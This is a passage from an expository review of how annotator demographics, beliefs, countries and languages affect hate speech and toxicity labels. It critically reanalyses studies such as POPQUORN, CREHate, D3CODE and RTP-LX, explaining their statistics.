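The trait effects are "fixed" because they are the same for everyone with a given trait. The two baselines are "random" because the model treats them as draws from a bell curve centred on zero. Pei and Jurgens included the comment's baseline but not the annotator's.

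The omission matters because each annotator rated 50 comments. Suppose that a sample includes ten Black annotators with 50 ratings each, and that two of the ten rate everything one point too high for reasons unrelated to race. One might be strict by temperament, and the other might have misread the scale. The group's average then rises by 0.2 points. Whether this looks like a racial difference depends on the standard error, the usual measure of how far an average could be off by chance. Suppose that annotators' baselines have a standard deviation of 0.5 and that the noise has one of 0.8. The standard error of the group's average is then:

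$$\text{without annotator baselines: } \sqrt{\frac{0.5^2+0.8^2}{500}} \approx 0.04$$

$$\text{with annotator baselines: } \sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{10}+\frac{0.8^2}{500}} \approx 0.16$$

The 0.2-point rise is almost five standard errors in the first calculation, which looks like overwhelming evidence of a group difference, but just over one in the second, which often happens by chance. The first calculation treats the 500 ratings as independent evidence about Black annotators, although they come from only ten people.

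Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, refitted the POPQUORN model with and without annotator baselines. The table shows some of the effects, with standard errors in brackets. They used people over 65 as the comparison group for age, so the age effects differ from those Pei and Jurgens reported.

| Trait | Comment baseline only | Both baselines | p-value with both |
|---|---|---|---|
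| Black (compared with Asian) | +0.18 (0.04) | +0.19 (0.16) | 0.24 |
| Hispanic (compared with Asian) | −0.41 (0.08) | −0.40 (0.28) | 0.16 |
| White (compared with Asian) | −0.11 (0.04) | −0.10 (0.13) | 0.46 |
| Non-binary (compared with men) | −0.23 (0.06) | −0.23 (0.21) | 0.29 |
| Aged 25–29 (compared with over 65) | −0.30 (0.04) | −0.30 (0.16) | 0.06 |

The effects barely changed, but their standard errors became about 3.5 times as large, and none of the previously significant trait effects remained significant. With 50 ratings per person, an increase of that size implies that differences between individual annotators accounted for about a quarter of the variation left after allowing for the comments.

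This removes the evidence for group differences but does not show that the groups are the same. For Black annotators, the 95% confidence interval now runs from about −0.13 to +0.50, so the true difference could be zero or half a point, which would be large on a five-point scale. More ratings from the same people would hardly narrow that range. If the true difference were the estimated 0.19 points, a study with POPQUORN's mix of groups would need roughly 1,500 annotators to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

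The 641-person experiment in *Annotators with Attitudes* passes the same test, because it used each person's average rating for a type of post and so counted people rather than ratings. However, its five posts of each type may not represent other posts of that type. The 173-person study included a baseline for each annotator and still found some effects of belief, though its model apparently had no baselines for the posts. Goyal and colleagues' odds ratios are more doubtful. Their model included the raters' ID numbers as a covariate, but they report only three degrees of freedom for it, far too few to give each of hundreds of raters a baseline. Raters judged hundreds of comments each on average, so the reported confidence intervals are probably much too narrow.

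Even real demographic effects may explain little of the variation in labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) studied judgements of sexism in 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, using baselines for both tweets and annotators. The content of the tweets accounted for most of the variation, and demographic traits accounted for about 8%. That 8% includes world region as well as gender, age, ethnicity and education, so the share within a single country could be smaller.

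### Group differences that depend on the text

A group of annotators may rate some comments differently from other groups without being stricter overall. To look for such differences, Maurer and colleagues added more than a hundred measures of the comments' language, such as the number of hateful words, to the POPQUORN model and let the effect of each annotator trait vary with them. Their statistical method pushed small or uncertain effects towards zero, and they counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, excluded zero.

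Of the seven effects that remained in POPQUORN, five were features of the text and two were interactions between an annotator trait and the text, so no trait remained as an effect on its own. Hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators', and men and women responded differently to comments that named people, such as Trump.

They did the same with the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which after filtering contained 3,556 social media comments judged by 1,385 annotators. Fifteen effects survived, and again none was the effect of a trait on its own. Older conservatives gave lower hate speech ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These differences can cancel out when ratings are averaged by age group. Ideology also changed how words expressing surprise affected ratings, and education changed the effect of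 words expressing uncertainty.

In the last surviving interaction, Hindu annotators seemed to respond differently to comments full of slang, misspellings and non-Latin characters. But Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators had happened to receive more of these comments and had tended to label them not hateful, which shows why such results need checking. Only the effect of negative words appeared in both datasets. The other interactions are best treated as leads for new studies, because the analyses included hundreds of possible effects in each dataset.

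Annotators' beliefs were more consistently linked to their ratings than demographics were in the two other datasets that Maurer and colleagues examined. In an international dataset, annotators who put more weight on protecting the vulnerable gave different ratings from others, and this difference appeared in both random halves of the annotators. In a large collection of American social media comments, the only two annotator characteristics linked to ratings in all three subsets were whether people were fine with seeing the comment and whether they wanted it removed. But this is unsurprising, because those two questions are close to asking for the toxicity rating again.

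*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, 2026) found more support for demographic differences. The study tested whether a comment's ratings formed two separate peaks, and whether dividing annotators by a trait explained the split better than dividing them into random groups of the same sizes. Gender and race consistently explained it better across four datasets, including the one from *Annotators with Attitudes*. The study also showed that pooling comments can hide such splits. If women find one comment toxic and men find another toxic, the two groups can have the same average rating while disagreeing about both comments.

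This is compatible with the POPQUORN reanalysis, which found no reliable difference in average strictness between groups. It would also fit the disagreements in both directions between Goyal and colleagues' pools. But the measure requires many annotators. Two of the four datasets have only five or six ratings per comment, so a group often has only two or three members for a given comment. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos say their measure is undefined for two people and of little use for three. In those two datasets, ratings of some comments stayed divided however the annotators were grouped.

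A model can allow for all this by letting each group's judgements shift by a different amount on each item. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) divides a judgement into the item's baseline, the group's shift on that item and an individual remainder. In one of its examples, most annotators do not find a text offensive, but a Japanese annotator does because of the history the text touches on. A model that applied the same "Japanese effect" to every text would miss this. Estimating these separate shifts requires far more annotators per item than most datasets have.

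### Disagreement within a community

Even when groups differ in their labels, members of the same group can still disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested agreement within groups on reclaimed slurs, where community membership should help most. They recruited 21 people through networks for Black, queer and female AI researchers. Six to nine members of the targeted community labelled 100 texts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the anti-gay f-word and the b-word. The texts included no information about the author, so annotators judged twice whether they would want each text reported as hate speech, once if the author belonged to the community and once if the author did not.

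The scores are Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read in the same way as kappa.

| Question | n-word | f-word | b-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclaimed use is this, if any? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Like kappa, alpha can be low when nearly everyone gives the same answer to nearly every item. That may explain the alpha of −0.06, if most Black annotators would report almost any use of the n-word by an outsider. But it cannot explain all the disagreement, because even when Chance and colleagues combined the kinds of reclaimed use into one category, all the annotators of a given slur agreed on only 11 to 13% of the texts.

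Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One tweet jokingly used the b-word for people who badly want "a lemonade moment", a phrase that one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another as nonsense. Some of it came from personal history. One trans participant belonged to the broad LGBTQ community but was still an outsider to the reclaimed use of the f-word. They said in an interview that they did not reclaim the word because they associated that use with gay men who are not trans.

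The study is small, and its participants do not represent their communities. Most were connected to AI research, some had grown up outside the United States, and not all were native speakers of English. They also had no training in the task. No outsiders labelled the same texts, so the scores cannot show whether insiders agree more than outsiders would. But these limits do little to weaken the evidence against letting any one member speak for a community. Six people recruited through the same network disagreed so much that a label from just one of them would depend heavily on who was chosen.

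The mixed-effects model leads to the same conclusion. When a project has only one Black annotator, the model cannot separate the effect of being Black from that person's own baseline, and more comments from the same person do not help. The project needs several annotators from the group, and needs to keep their individual labels so that someone can check whether they agree. Maurer and colleagues suggest putting the extra effort into the comments that need it, for example by asking many women from different backgrounds to label slurs against women.

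A single insider can still supply facts. One Indian annotator can tell a team that "peaceful" is sometimes used as a slur for Muslims, and the others can check this and use it. They can't check one annotator's view of whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable in the same way, because another member of the same community may know just as much and disagree.

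## The same English posts judged in different countries

People in Australia, Singapore and South Africa can all read the same English post, so researchers can compare their labels without translating anything. When the text and the language stay fixed, any consistent difference between countries must come from the annotators. It can still have several sources:

- **Norms.** A joke about religion may be acceptable in one country and shocking in another.
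- **Knowledge.** Annotators may not know a foreign slur, party or scandal.
- **Fluency.** Someone who learned English at school may miss a tone that a native speaker hears.
- **Scale habits.** Two people can find a post equally bad and still give it a 2 and a 4, because one of them avoids high numbers.

When people in different countries score the same English posts, the design cannot separate differences in norms from differences in how people use the rating scale, which are especially easy to mistake for norms. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) had different groups score AI-generated images from 0 to 4 and compared their scores with trained raters' verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe". East Asian raters separated safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups did. But as their scores rose from 1 to 3, the chance that the trained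 raters had called the image unsafe did not rise consistently. The study compared ethnic groups, but the same problem would affect any comparison of average scores between countries. A yes-or-no question avoids part of the problem, although people can still differ in how bad a post must be before they say yes.

### CREHate

For *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) built CREHate, a dataset of 1,580 posts that people in each of five countries (Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States) labelled as hateful or not. Of these, 980 came from an existing, mostly American collection, and the other 600 came in equal numbers from the other four countries. To find the new posts, the team asked residents which groups people in their country often target and which words are used against them, then searched for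 these on Reddit and under news videos on YouTube. Two local people labelled 300 comments from each country, and the team kept 50 that both called hateful, 50 that neither did and 50 on which they disagreed. A third of the new posts had therefore already divided people in their home country, so perfect agreement between countries was unlikely.

Five annotators from each country labelled every post, and their majority vote became that country's label. The five countries' labels all matched on 56.2% of posts. Four matched on another 25.5%, which leaves 18.3% on which the countries split three to two. The average agreement between two countries was much higher, at 78.8%, because most pairs of countries still match when one country differs from the rest. Five countries make ten pairs. Six of them match in a four-to-one split and four in a three-to-two split, so the average is:

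$$0.562 \times 1 + 0.255 \times 0.6 + 0.183 \times 0.4 \approx 0.788$$

Some of the disagreements seem to come from gaps in knowledge. One Australian post uses "abbos", a slur for Aboriginal people. The American and Singaporean majorities did not call the post hateful, but the other three did. In other cases outsiders were stricter than locals. A post from Singapore complained that Malays are "holier than thou", and the Australian and British majorities called it hateful, but the Singaporean majority did not.

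Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7% of posts, and Singapore and South Africa least often, on 74.0%. In eight of the ten pairs, annotators from one country called significantly more posts hateful than annotators from the other, so part of the disagreement comes from how strict they were overall. Lee and colleagues also found that countries agreed less the further apart their cultures were on an established index (correlation −0.66). But the ten pairs come from only five countries, so one unusual country, such as Singapore, affects four of the ten pairs.

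### Comparison with random groups

Any two groups of five people will disagree on some posts, even if everyone comes from the same country. To measure this ordinary disagreement, Lee and colleagues randomly drew two groups of five from each post's 25 labels, regardless of the annotators' nationality, and checked whether the groups' majority votes matched. They repeated this 100,000 times for the whole dataset. On average, the groups agreed on 81% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

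Average agreement between pairs of countries was 2.58 standard deviations lower than between random groups (2.62 elsewhere in the paper). Only about one random regrouping in 200 would agree so little, so the gap between countries is larger than ordinary disagreement would produce. The pairs varied widely, from Australia and Britain, which were 3.2 standard deviations above random groups, to Singapore and South Africa, which were 8.4 below.

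The gap is still small. Pairs of countries disagreed on about 21% of posts and random groups on about 19%, so most of the disagreement between two countries' labels would have appeared between any two mixed groups of five. Even Singapore and South Africa disagreed on only 26%, seven points above the random level. The five countries agreed on only 56.2% of posts, which could easily lead readers to attribute far more of the disagreement to culture than this test supports.

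The test may also overstate how unlikely the gap is, because it shuffles individual labels rather than annotators. Singapore's 103 annotators supplied about 77 labels each on average, so a few unusually strict ones would affect many of the country's labels, but the shuffling scatters their labels among mixed groups. The POPQUORN estimates have a similar problem, since a few strict raters could make a whole group look different. A few strict annotators probably can't explain a gap of eight standard deviations, however.

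A harder problem is that the annotators differed in much more than where they lived.

| | Australia | Britain | Singapore | South Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting platform | Prolific | Prolific | Tictag | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
| Annotators in their twenties | 52% | 28% | 60% | 73% | 3% |
| Largest racial group | White, 68% | White, 89% | Asian, 100% | Black, 77% | White, 87% |

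Annotators in Singapore gave the most unusual labels, but they were also the only ones recruited through Tictag, so the difference may come from their country, their platform or both. Lee and colleagues found significant differences by race, gender and education as well as by country, but race and country overlap so much in this sample that their effects can hardly be separated.

### Sarcasm and divisive topics

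To find out why countries disagreed, two members of Lee and colleagues' team read 400 of the 692 posts with mixed labels and assigned each a likely cause. They attributed 44.3% of the disagreement to ambiguous wording and 37.5% to subjective reactions. Sarcasm was the most common specific cause, as in "Gays have cards? are they sparkly?" Annotators' own views on divisive topics came next. For example, one post accuses an Irish person of supporting the IRA's killing of two Australians, and readers may judge it according to their view of the conflict in Northern Ireland.

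These causes are informed guesses, because the two researchers worked from the posts and did not ask the annotators for their reasons. The researchers agreed only moderately before discussing their answers, with a kappa of 0.56. Their categories also overlap. An annotator who doesn't know a country's politics can miss a sarcastic remark about it, so missing knowledge may have caused some of the disagreement they attributed to sarcasm. The category for posts that don't contain enough information includes a question about the "repeal of 377A", which makes sense only to someone who knows that 377A was Singapore's law against sex between men.

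The rate of "I don't know" answers is more direct evidence of missing knowledge. Australian annotators gave this answer about 5% of the time on Australian posts and about 14% of the time on South African posts, and these rates reflect only the gaps they noticed.

### How models matched each country's labels

Lee and colleagues asked five language models from 2022 and 2023 whether each post was hateful, using five wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. The table shows the share of posts on which the two best models matched each country's label, and how naming the country in which the post should be judged affected GPT-4's results.

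| Model and question | Britain | United States | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.7% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4, country named | 79.7% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 77.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.5% | 70.6% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 71.9% |

The paper concludes that the GPT models favour the "core Anglosphere" of Australia, Britain and the United States, but the table only partly supports this. GPT-4 matched South Africa as well as it matched Australia, and GPT-3.5 matched Singapore better than it matched the United States. The clearest result is that GPT-4 did worse on Singapore's labels. Noisy labels don't fully explain this difference, because on posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 still matched 95% of American labels and 87% of Singaporean ones.

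People in other countries also had trouble matching Singapore's labels. GPT-4's 74.7% agreement with Singapore is slightly above the 74.0% between South Africa and Singapore. Its average agreement across all five countries, 78.2%, is close to the average between two countries, and its labels were closest to the American ones. Naming a country changed 6.5 to 8% of its answers without making them more accurate. Either the model lacked the local knowledge, or a country's name alone was not enough to make it use that knowledge. Newer models have since replaced all five, so these scores describe the models of late 2023.

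### Raters in 21 countries

CREHate covers five countries, three of them culturally close. For *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, which they grouped into eight regions. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) describes the data. Differences between recruitment platforms might explain Singapore's labels in CREHate, but they cannot explain these results, because everyone was recruited through the same platform.

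The team aimed to recruit at least 500 people in each region and 100 in each country, with men, women and people under 30 each making up no more than 60% of a region's participants. It mostly succeeded, but recruited only 43 people in South Korea and 57 in Qatar. It also wanted at least 15% of each region's participants to be 50 or older, but reached only 10% in Sub-Saharan Africa. All participants said they read and wrote English well.

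Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five were obviously harmless, and the team removed anyone who rated any of those as offensive. The other comments came from a pool of 4,554 in Jigsaw's toxicity datasets. Half of the pool was likely to divide people, 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and 10% expressed moral feelings. At least three people from every region rated each comment.

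Participants in the region that the study calls Arab Culture (Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) gave the highest average rating, 1.19 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 4. Latin America followed with 1.13. Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) shared the lowest average, 0.80. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly. The differences remained when Davani and colleagues controlled separately for age, gender and self-reported social status. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language. This made the regional differences somewhat smaller but did not remove them, so different definitions of "offensive" do not fully explain them.

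The highest and lowest regional averages differ by 0.39 points, about a third of the standard deviation of individual ratings. Regional averages also hide differences between neighbouring countries. China had the lowest average of all, below 0.6, which lowered the Sinosphere's average. Davani and colleagues could not tell whether this came from Chinese norms or from the particular people they recruited, so they repeated the regional analysis without China and still found differences between regions.

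China had more effect on another test, in which annotators in countries culturally closer to the United States gave lower ratings. The trend was significant only after the team removed China, one of the 21 countries, so it needs confirmation from a new sample.

The team also compared each region's majority labels with the scores of Perspective, Jigsaw's classifier. The match was closest for Latin America and Arab Culture, and weakest for the Sinosphere and Oceania. Davani and colleagues suggest that companies often hire crowdworkers in the Global South, and that the classifier may have learned these workers' views. A simpler explanation, which they also raise, is that Perspective gives fairly high scores, so it tends to match people who often call comments offensive.

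### Who chose "I do not understand"

Participants could also choose "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe chose it for about 6% of comments on average, compared with 4% in the region made up of India and Singapore, 3% in Latin America and Arab Culture, and 2% in the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa. Women chose it for 5% of comments and men for 3%, and people aged 50 or over chose it slightly more often than younger people.

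Regions with many native English speakers reported the most trouble with English comments, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the button measured fluency. Native speakers may be better at noticing that they have missed a reference, or more willing to admit it. People elsewhere had to be fluent in English to take part, which may have made them reluctant to say that they didn't understand. *D3CODE* does not test these explanations. In CREHate, Americans chose "I don't know" about half as often as annotators in the other four countries, so native speakers do not always use such a button more.

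Most projects discard answers in which annotators say they did not understand a post. Davani and colleagues point out that this removes more responses from some groups than from others. It would be a worse mistake to treat a low rate of these answers as proof of good comprehension, because a team would then put the most trust in the people who least often said they did not understand.

### Moral values as an explanation

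To investigate the regional differences, Davani and colleagues used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that people everywhere judge right and wrong using several distinct concerns but weigh them differently. After rating the comments, participants answered 36 questions that measured six concerns on a scale from 1 to 5. The six are Care (concern about physical and emotional harm to others), Purity (concern about bodily and spiritual contamination), Equality, Proportionality (rewards in line with merit), Loyalty and Authority.

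The team then tested for mediation, which means that one thing affects another through a third. For example, living in a certain region might make people value Care more, and valuing Care might make them rate comments as more offensive. A simple version has two equations:

$$\text{Care} = a \times \text{region} + \text{other factors}$$

$$\text{rating} = c \times \text{region} + b \times \text{Care} + \text{other factors}$$

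Here $a$ is how much Care differs between two regions, and $b$ is how much the rating rises with each extra point of Care among people in the same region. The product $a \times b$ is the part of the regional difference in ratings that Care accounts for, and $c$ is the rest.

Of the six concerns, only Care and Purity were significant mediators, and their effects were small. A person who scored one point above their country's average on Care rated comments 0.14 points higher. For Purity, the increase was 0.05 points. If two regions differed by half a point on Care, this would account for about 0.07 points of the difference in their ratings. The gap between the highest and lowest regions was 0.39 points.

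The calculation also cannot show that moral values cause the ratings. Nobody can assign people at random to value Care, so something else, such as religion or education, could raise both the Care score and the ratings. Participants answered the moral questions after reading dozens of comments, many chosen because people disagreed about how toxic they were. Someone upset by the comments might have expressed more concern about harm as a result.

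People's habits in using rating scales are another possible cause. Both the ratings and the Care score come from five-point scales, so people who favour high numbers will score high on both. When Davani and colleagues sorted participants into six clusters by their moral answers, one cluster agreed strongly with statements of every kind and another agreed with very little. Some of those people may hold strong or weak views on all the moral concerns, or they may just answer questionnaires differently. If scale habits were the whole explanation, the other concerns should have been mediators too, so Care probably does matter in some way. Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis supports this, since Care was the only trait that predicted ratings on its own in both random halves of the participants.

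Davani and colleagues also conclude that individuals' values matter more than those of their country, but their estimates don't establish this. They split each person's Care score into the country's average and the person's distance from it. The personal part had a significant effect of 0.14 points. The country's average had a larger estimated effect, 0.27 points, but it was not significant (p = 0.087). The country estimate is less certain because there are only 21 countries. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.58, so the data are compatible with no country effect and also with one several times as large as the personal effect.

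### What a country average hides

In the same study, differences between people accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for regions. Knowing where someone lives therefore helps very little in predicting how they will rate comments.

Agreement within regions was also low. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it ranged from 0.09 in the Sinosphere to 0.14 in North America, Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa. Agreement between people in a region and people elsewhere was 0.09 to 0.11, so people in most regions agreed only slightly more with each other than with the rest of the world. The regions also did not split consistently between the West and the rest. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Arab Culture and the Indian region found a comment about adultery, same-sex marriage and "God's law" offensive, while majorities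 in Western Europe, Oceania, the Sinosphere and Sub-Saharan Africa did not. With as few as three people per region, some of these majorities could easily change if other people took part.

Maurer and colleagues found that raters' personal characteristics can affect their ratings differently in different countries. In their reanalysis, age and social status had different effects in Egypt than elsewhere, as did social status and belief in equality in China. Egyptian participants also responded differently to abusive words, but only in one of the two random halves of the sample. A team that had recruited only that half might have reported this difference as a fact about Egypt.

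Participants also had to read and write English well, which excluded most Egyptians and Brazilians. Those who remained were probably richer and better educated than average in their countries. The study did not ask about caste or sexual orientation, partly because some questions would have been too sensitive and the categories had to work in every country. It used only English comments, so it cannot show how the same people would judge insults in their own languages.

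The five Singaporean annotators who judged CREHate's post about Malays may well have included no Malays. The dataset records all of Singapore's annotators as "Asian", without specifying whether they were Chinese, Malay or Indian. But nearly all Malays in Singapore are Muslim, and only 5% of Singapore's annotators were. If five of them were picked at random, the chance that none was Muslim would be more than three in four. The majority's judgment that the post was not hateful may therefore reflect the views of people outside the group it insulted, rather than local knowledge that annotators in other countries lacked.

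## The same items labelled in different languages

People who don't read English can take part in a comparison only if someone translates the items, and translation changes them. An insult may come out milder or harsher, and a joke about an American politician may lose its point. So when Slovak and English-speaking annotators label the same item differently, the difference may come from the wording as well as from the annotators.

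### How RTP-LX was built

In building the RTP-LX corpus, De Wynter and colleagues tried to keep items comparable across languages while adapting them to each one. They started with 1,000 English prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, an earlier collection of nearly 100,000 sentences from Reddit. They selected the prompts by the scores that Jigsaw's Perspective classifier gave to each prompt and to the rest of its sentence.

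One professional translator per language then transcreated the prompts, replacing cultural references with local equivalents to keep the same effect. The team gives the example of a Haitian French version that replaces George Washington with Toussaint Louverture, who led the Haitian Revolution. The translators saw how each sentence continued, which helped them preserve its intent, and they could use any dialect they knew. They kept many American references, such as Donald Trump, because these needed no replacement. De Wynter and colleagues don't know how many prompts the translators adapted.

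Most languages also have 50 to 100 culture-specific prompts, such as the Thai question about the role of a monarch. Team members looked for prompts that were hard to translate into English and could lead to text that would offend a native speaker. These prompts cover subjects that American Reddit users rarely discuss, but the prompts can't be used to compare languages because they have no English counterparts. The corpus has since grown to 38 languages. According to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, ten of these, including Slovak, Vietnamese and Welsh, have no culture-specific prompts because of the cost.

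Three other native speakers of each language rated every item on eight scales. One scale measures overall toxicity from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The other seven cover bias, identity attacks, insults, microaggressions, violence, self-harm and sexual content, and each has three levels: absent, possibly offensive in some contexts, and explicitly harmful. Annotators need to know those contexts to use the middle level reliably.

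### A common set of values

All the annotators received the same short statement of values, with instructions to use their own judgement and consult the statement only when in doubt. It has two parts, which de Wynter and colleagues call value sets A and B. Set A concerns how people treat one another and includes respect, tolerance, fairness and the avoidance of violence and hate. Set B contains values that belong to a political system, party, religion or policy, such as a view on when abortion should become illegal. Ideally, content should appear to follow set A but not set B.

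Without a shared reference, a 4 from the Thai team might mean something different from a 4 from the Danish team. But annotators are most likely to be in doubt about the items where local norms matter most. A Thai annotator who was unsure about the question about monarchs would find nothing against it in set A, and might give it a low rating despite the Thai taboo. The values are not culturally neutral either. Set A includes not preferring one sex or religion to another, which many religious conservatives would dispute, and one example in set B is the federal minimum wage, an American political issue.

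*HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets with three annotators for each language or country, was stricter and had them all follow one detailed definition of hate speech. This makes the labels easier to compare but leaves less room for local judgement. The RTP-LX instructions fall between the prescriptive and descriptive guidelines that Röttger and colleagues distinguish, a middle ground they warn against. If two RTP-LX teams disagree, they may have different norms, or one team may have consulted the shared values more often.

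### Agreement within each language

De Wynter and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of kappa for ordered scales. It counts a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{average observed disagreement}}{\text{average disagreement expected by chance}}$$

They calculated it for each pair of annotators and averaged the results, which gave 0.62 overall, with a spread of 0.2. Agreement was fairly even across the eight scales. On Landis and Koch's verbal scale, 0.62 is "substantial". The figure can't be compared directly with ordinary kappas, because it counts near misses as partial agreement. It also measures agreement only between annotators who worked in the same language, so two teams could each have a high kappa and still disagree with each other about most items.

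### Comparison with the English labels

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) compared the teams with one another in *XDecideBench*, a benchmark of AI models that give a probability for each possible answer. They needed to know how far the correct answers in RTP-LX vary by locale. They paired 200 English items with the matching items in 37 other locales, for a total of 7,400 pairs. Each item's gold label was the median of its three ratings.

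| Scale | Labels that differ from English | Differ by two or more levels | Average difference from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (5 levels) | 54.3% | 16.7% | −0.27 |
| Insult (3 levels) | 34.5% | 14.9% | +0.08 |
| Bias (3) | 27.1% | 13.0% | +0.07 |
| Identity attack (3) | 26.0% | 12.0% | +0.09 |
| Violence (3) | 13.6% | 5.8% | +0.09 |
| Microaggression (3) | 10.4% | 4.8% | +0.15 |
| Sexual content (3) | 10.3% | 3.9% | +0.07 |
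| Self-harm (3) | 2.4% | 1.3% | +0.03 |
| All eight scales | 22.3% | 9.0% | +0.04 |

The toxicity labels differed in 4,016 of the 7,400 pairs. This is the highest rate in the table, partly because toxicity has five levels, which gives teams more ways to differ. The overall figure of 22% is an average over very different scales, and agreement on self-harm is probably near-perfect only because few prompts mention it. The table also counts a difference between "no toxicity" and "slightly toxic" the same as one between "very toxic" and "extreme toxicity", which would matter little to most developers.

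In about 15% of pairs on the three-level scales, one team's label was "no insult" and the other's was "explicitly harmful". Because the labels are medians, at least two of the three annotators on each team must have chosen those extremes, unless the released data contain an error, which is less likely.

Šuppa and Kopčan say that a gap between languages on RTP-LX shows how well a model predicts local labels and includes differences between the annotators each locale happened to have. They do not present such gaps as a measure of culture.

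### Chance differences between teams of three

Some of these differences must be ordinary disagreement, like that between the random groups in CREHate. How much depends on how widely people's ratings vary. Suppose that a share $F$ of the population would rate an item at or below a certain level. The median of three ratings is at or below that level if at least two of the three are, which has the probability

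$$3F^2(1-F) + F^3 = 3F^2 - 2F^3$$

For example, suppose 60% of people would give an item a 3, 20% a 2 and 20% a 4. The median is then 3 with probability 0.792, and 2 or 4 with probability 0.104 each. Two independent teams get the same median with probability 0.792² + 2 × 0.104², or about 0.65, so they differ about 35% of the time. The table compares this with a narrower and a wider spread of opinion.

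| Spread of ratings in one population | Two teams' medians differ | Differ by two or more levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% over three levels | 11% | 0.2% |
| 20%, 60%, 20% over three levels | 35% | 2% |
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 20%, 10% over five levels | 61% | 16% |
| *Observed in RTP-LX (toxicity)* | *54%* | *17%* |

With the widest spread, chance alone would produce figures close to those in RTP-LX, but annotators who varied that much could hardly have reached a weighted kappa of 0.62. With the two narrower spreads, chance would account for between a fifth and two thirds of the differing labels, but very few of those that differed by two or more levels. The individual ratings are public, so anyone could work out which spread is most accurate.

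This calculation assumes that a different team rates each item. If the same three people rated all of a locale's items, as they apparently did, two lenient annotators would be enough to lower the median on many items. Agreement with the English toxicity labels ranged from 23% in Slovak to 58% in Brazilian Portuguese. It would be surprising if culture alone put Slovaks further from the English team than Thais, Japanese or Saudis, and an unusual Slovak team seems at least as likely an explanation.

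The English team could be unusual too, and this would affect the results more because all 37 comparisons include it. If it rated one item too high, that item could produce up to 37 mismatches. The averages give some reason to suspect that the English team was unusual, because the other locales gave lower toxicity ratings than it did but higher ratings on all seven specific harms. If they were just more tolerant, their ratings for insults and identity attacks should have been lower too. Perhaps the English annotators used the upper part of the toxicity scale more freely, or gave more weight to something the other scales don't capture.

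### The effects of translation

RTP-LX's translated prompts may be less toxic than the originals, regardless of culture, because the team selected the prompts by the toxicity scores of their English wording and didn't select the translations in the same way. Some prompts will have scored highly because of an English word with no equally strong equivalent in the other language, so the translations should be somewhat milder on average. This doesn't explain why annotators in the other locales gave slightly higher ratings for insults.

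Transcreation can also make a prompt more offensive. Replacing Washington with Louverture keeps the role of national founder, but Washington owned slaves and Louverture was born into slavery, so a remark about one can have racial overtones that the same remark about the other lacks. The team has no count of the adapted prompts, so it can't easily check whether they account for the larger differences. Each language also had only one translator, whose preferred equivalent for a common English swear word could affect dozens of items.

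Dialect adds to the problem, as it did for sarcasm in Abu Farha and Magdy's study. The Arabic prompts include Egyptian, Levantine and Saudi Arabic, so a low toxicity rating for a Saudi prompt might mean the annotators found it harmless or missed the insult.

### A comparison that could isolate culture

To separate culture from these other causes, a project would need at least two independent teams in each locale. If two Slovak teams label the same Slovak text, their disagreements come only from differences between individuals. Disagreements between a Slovak team and an English one also reflect wording and culture. To estimate the effect of wording, Slovaks who are fluent in English could label some items in the original and others in translation, while a second group does the reverse. The remaining disagreement between the locales would then be roughly the effect of culture. This estimate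 would still be imperfect, because bilingual Slovaks may not judge English text as other Slovaks would if they could read it.

*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) uses part of this design. Its English, Urdu and Spanish teams each had three annotators, and all of them labelled 510 tweets in English translation. This was meant to align the teams' standards. The teams also trained together and met regularly to resolve discrepancies, so their labels can't show how much they would have differed on their own.

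In *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) came closer, although they studied hate speech in memes rather than toxicity in text. They translated the captions of 300 memes from English into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and two native speakers checked each translation. They excluded captions with wordplay, which is hard to translate. At least five people from one country then labelled each version: Americans for English, Germans for German, Mexicans for Spanish, Indians for Hindi and Chinese for Mandarin.

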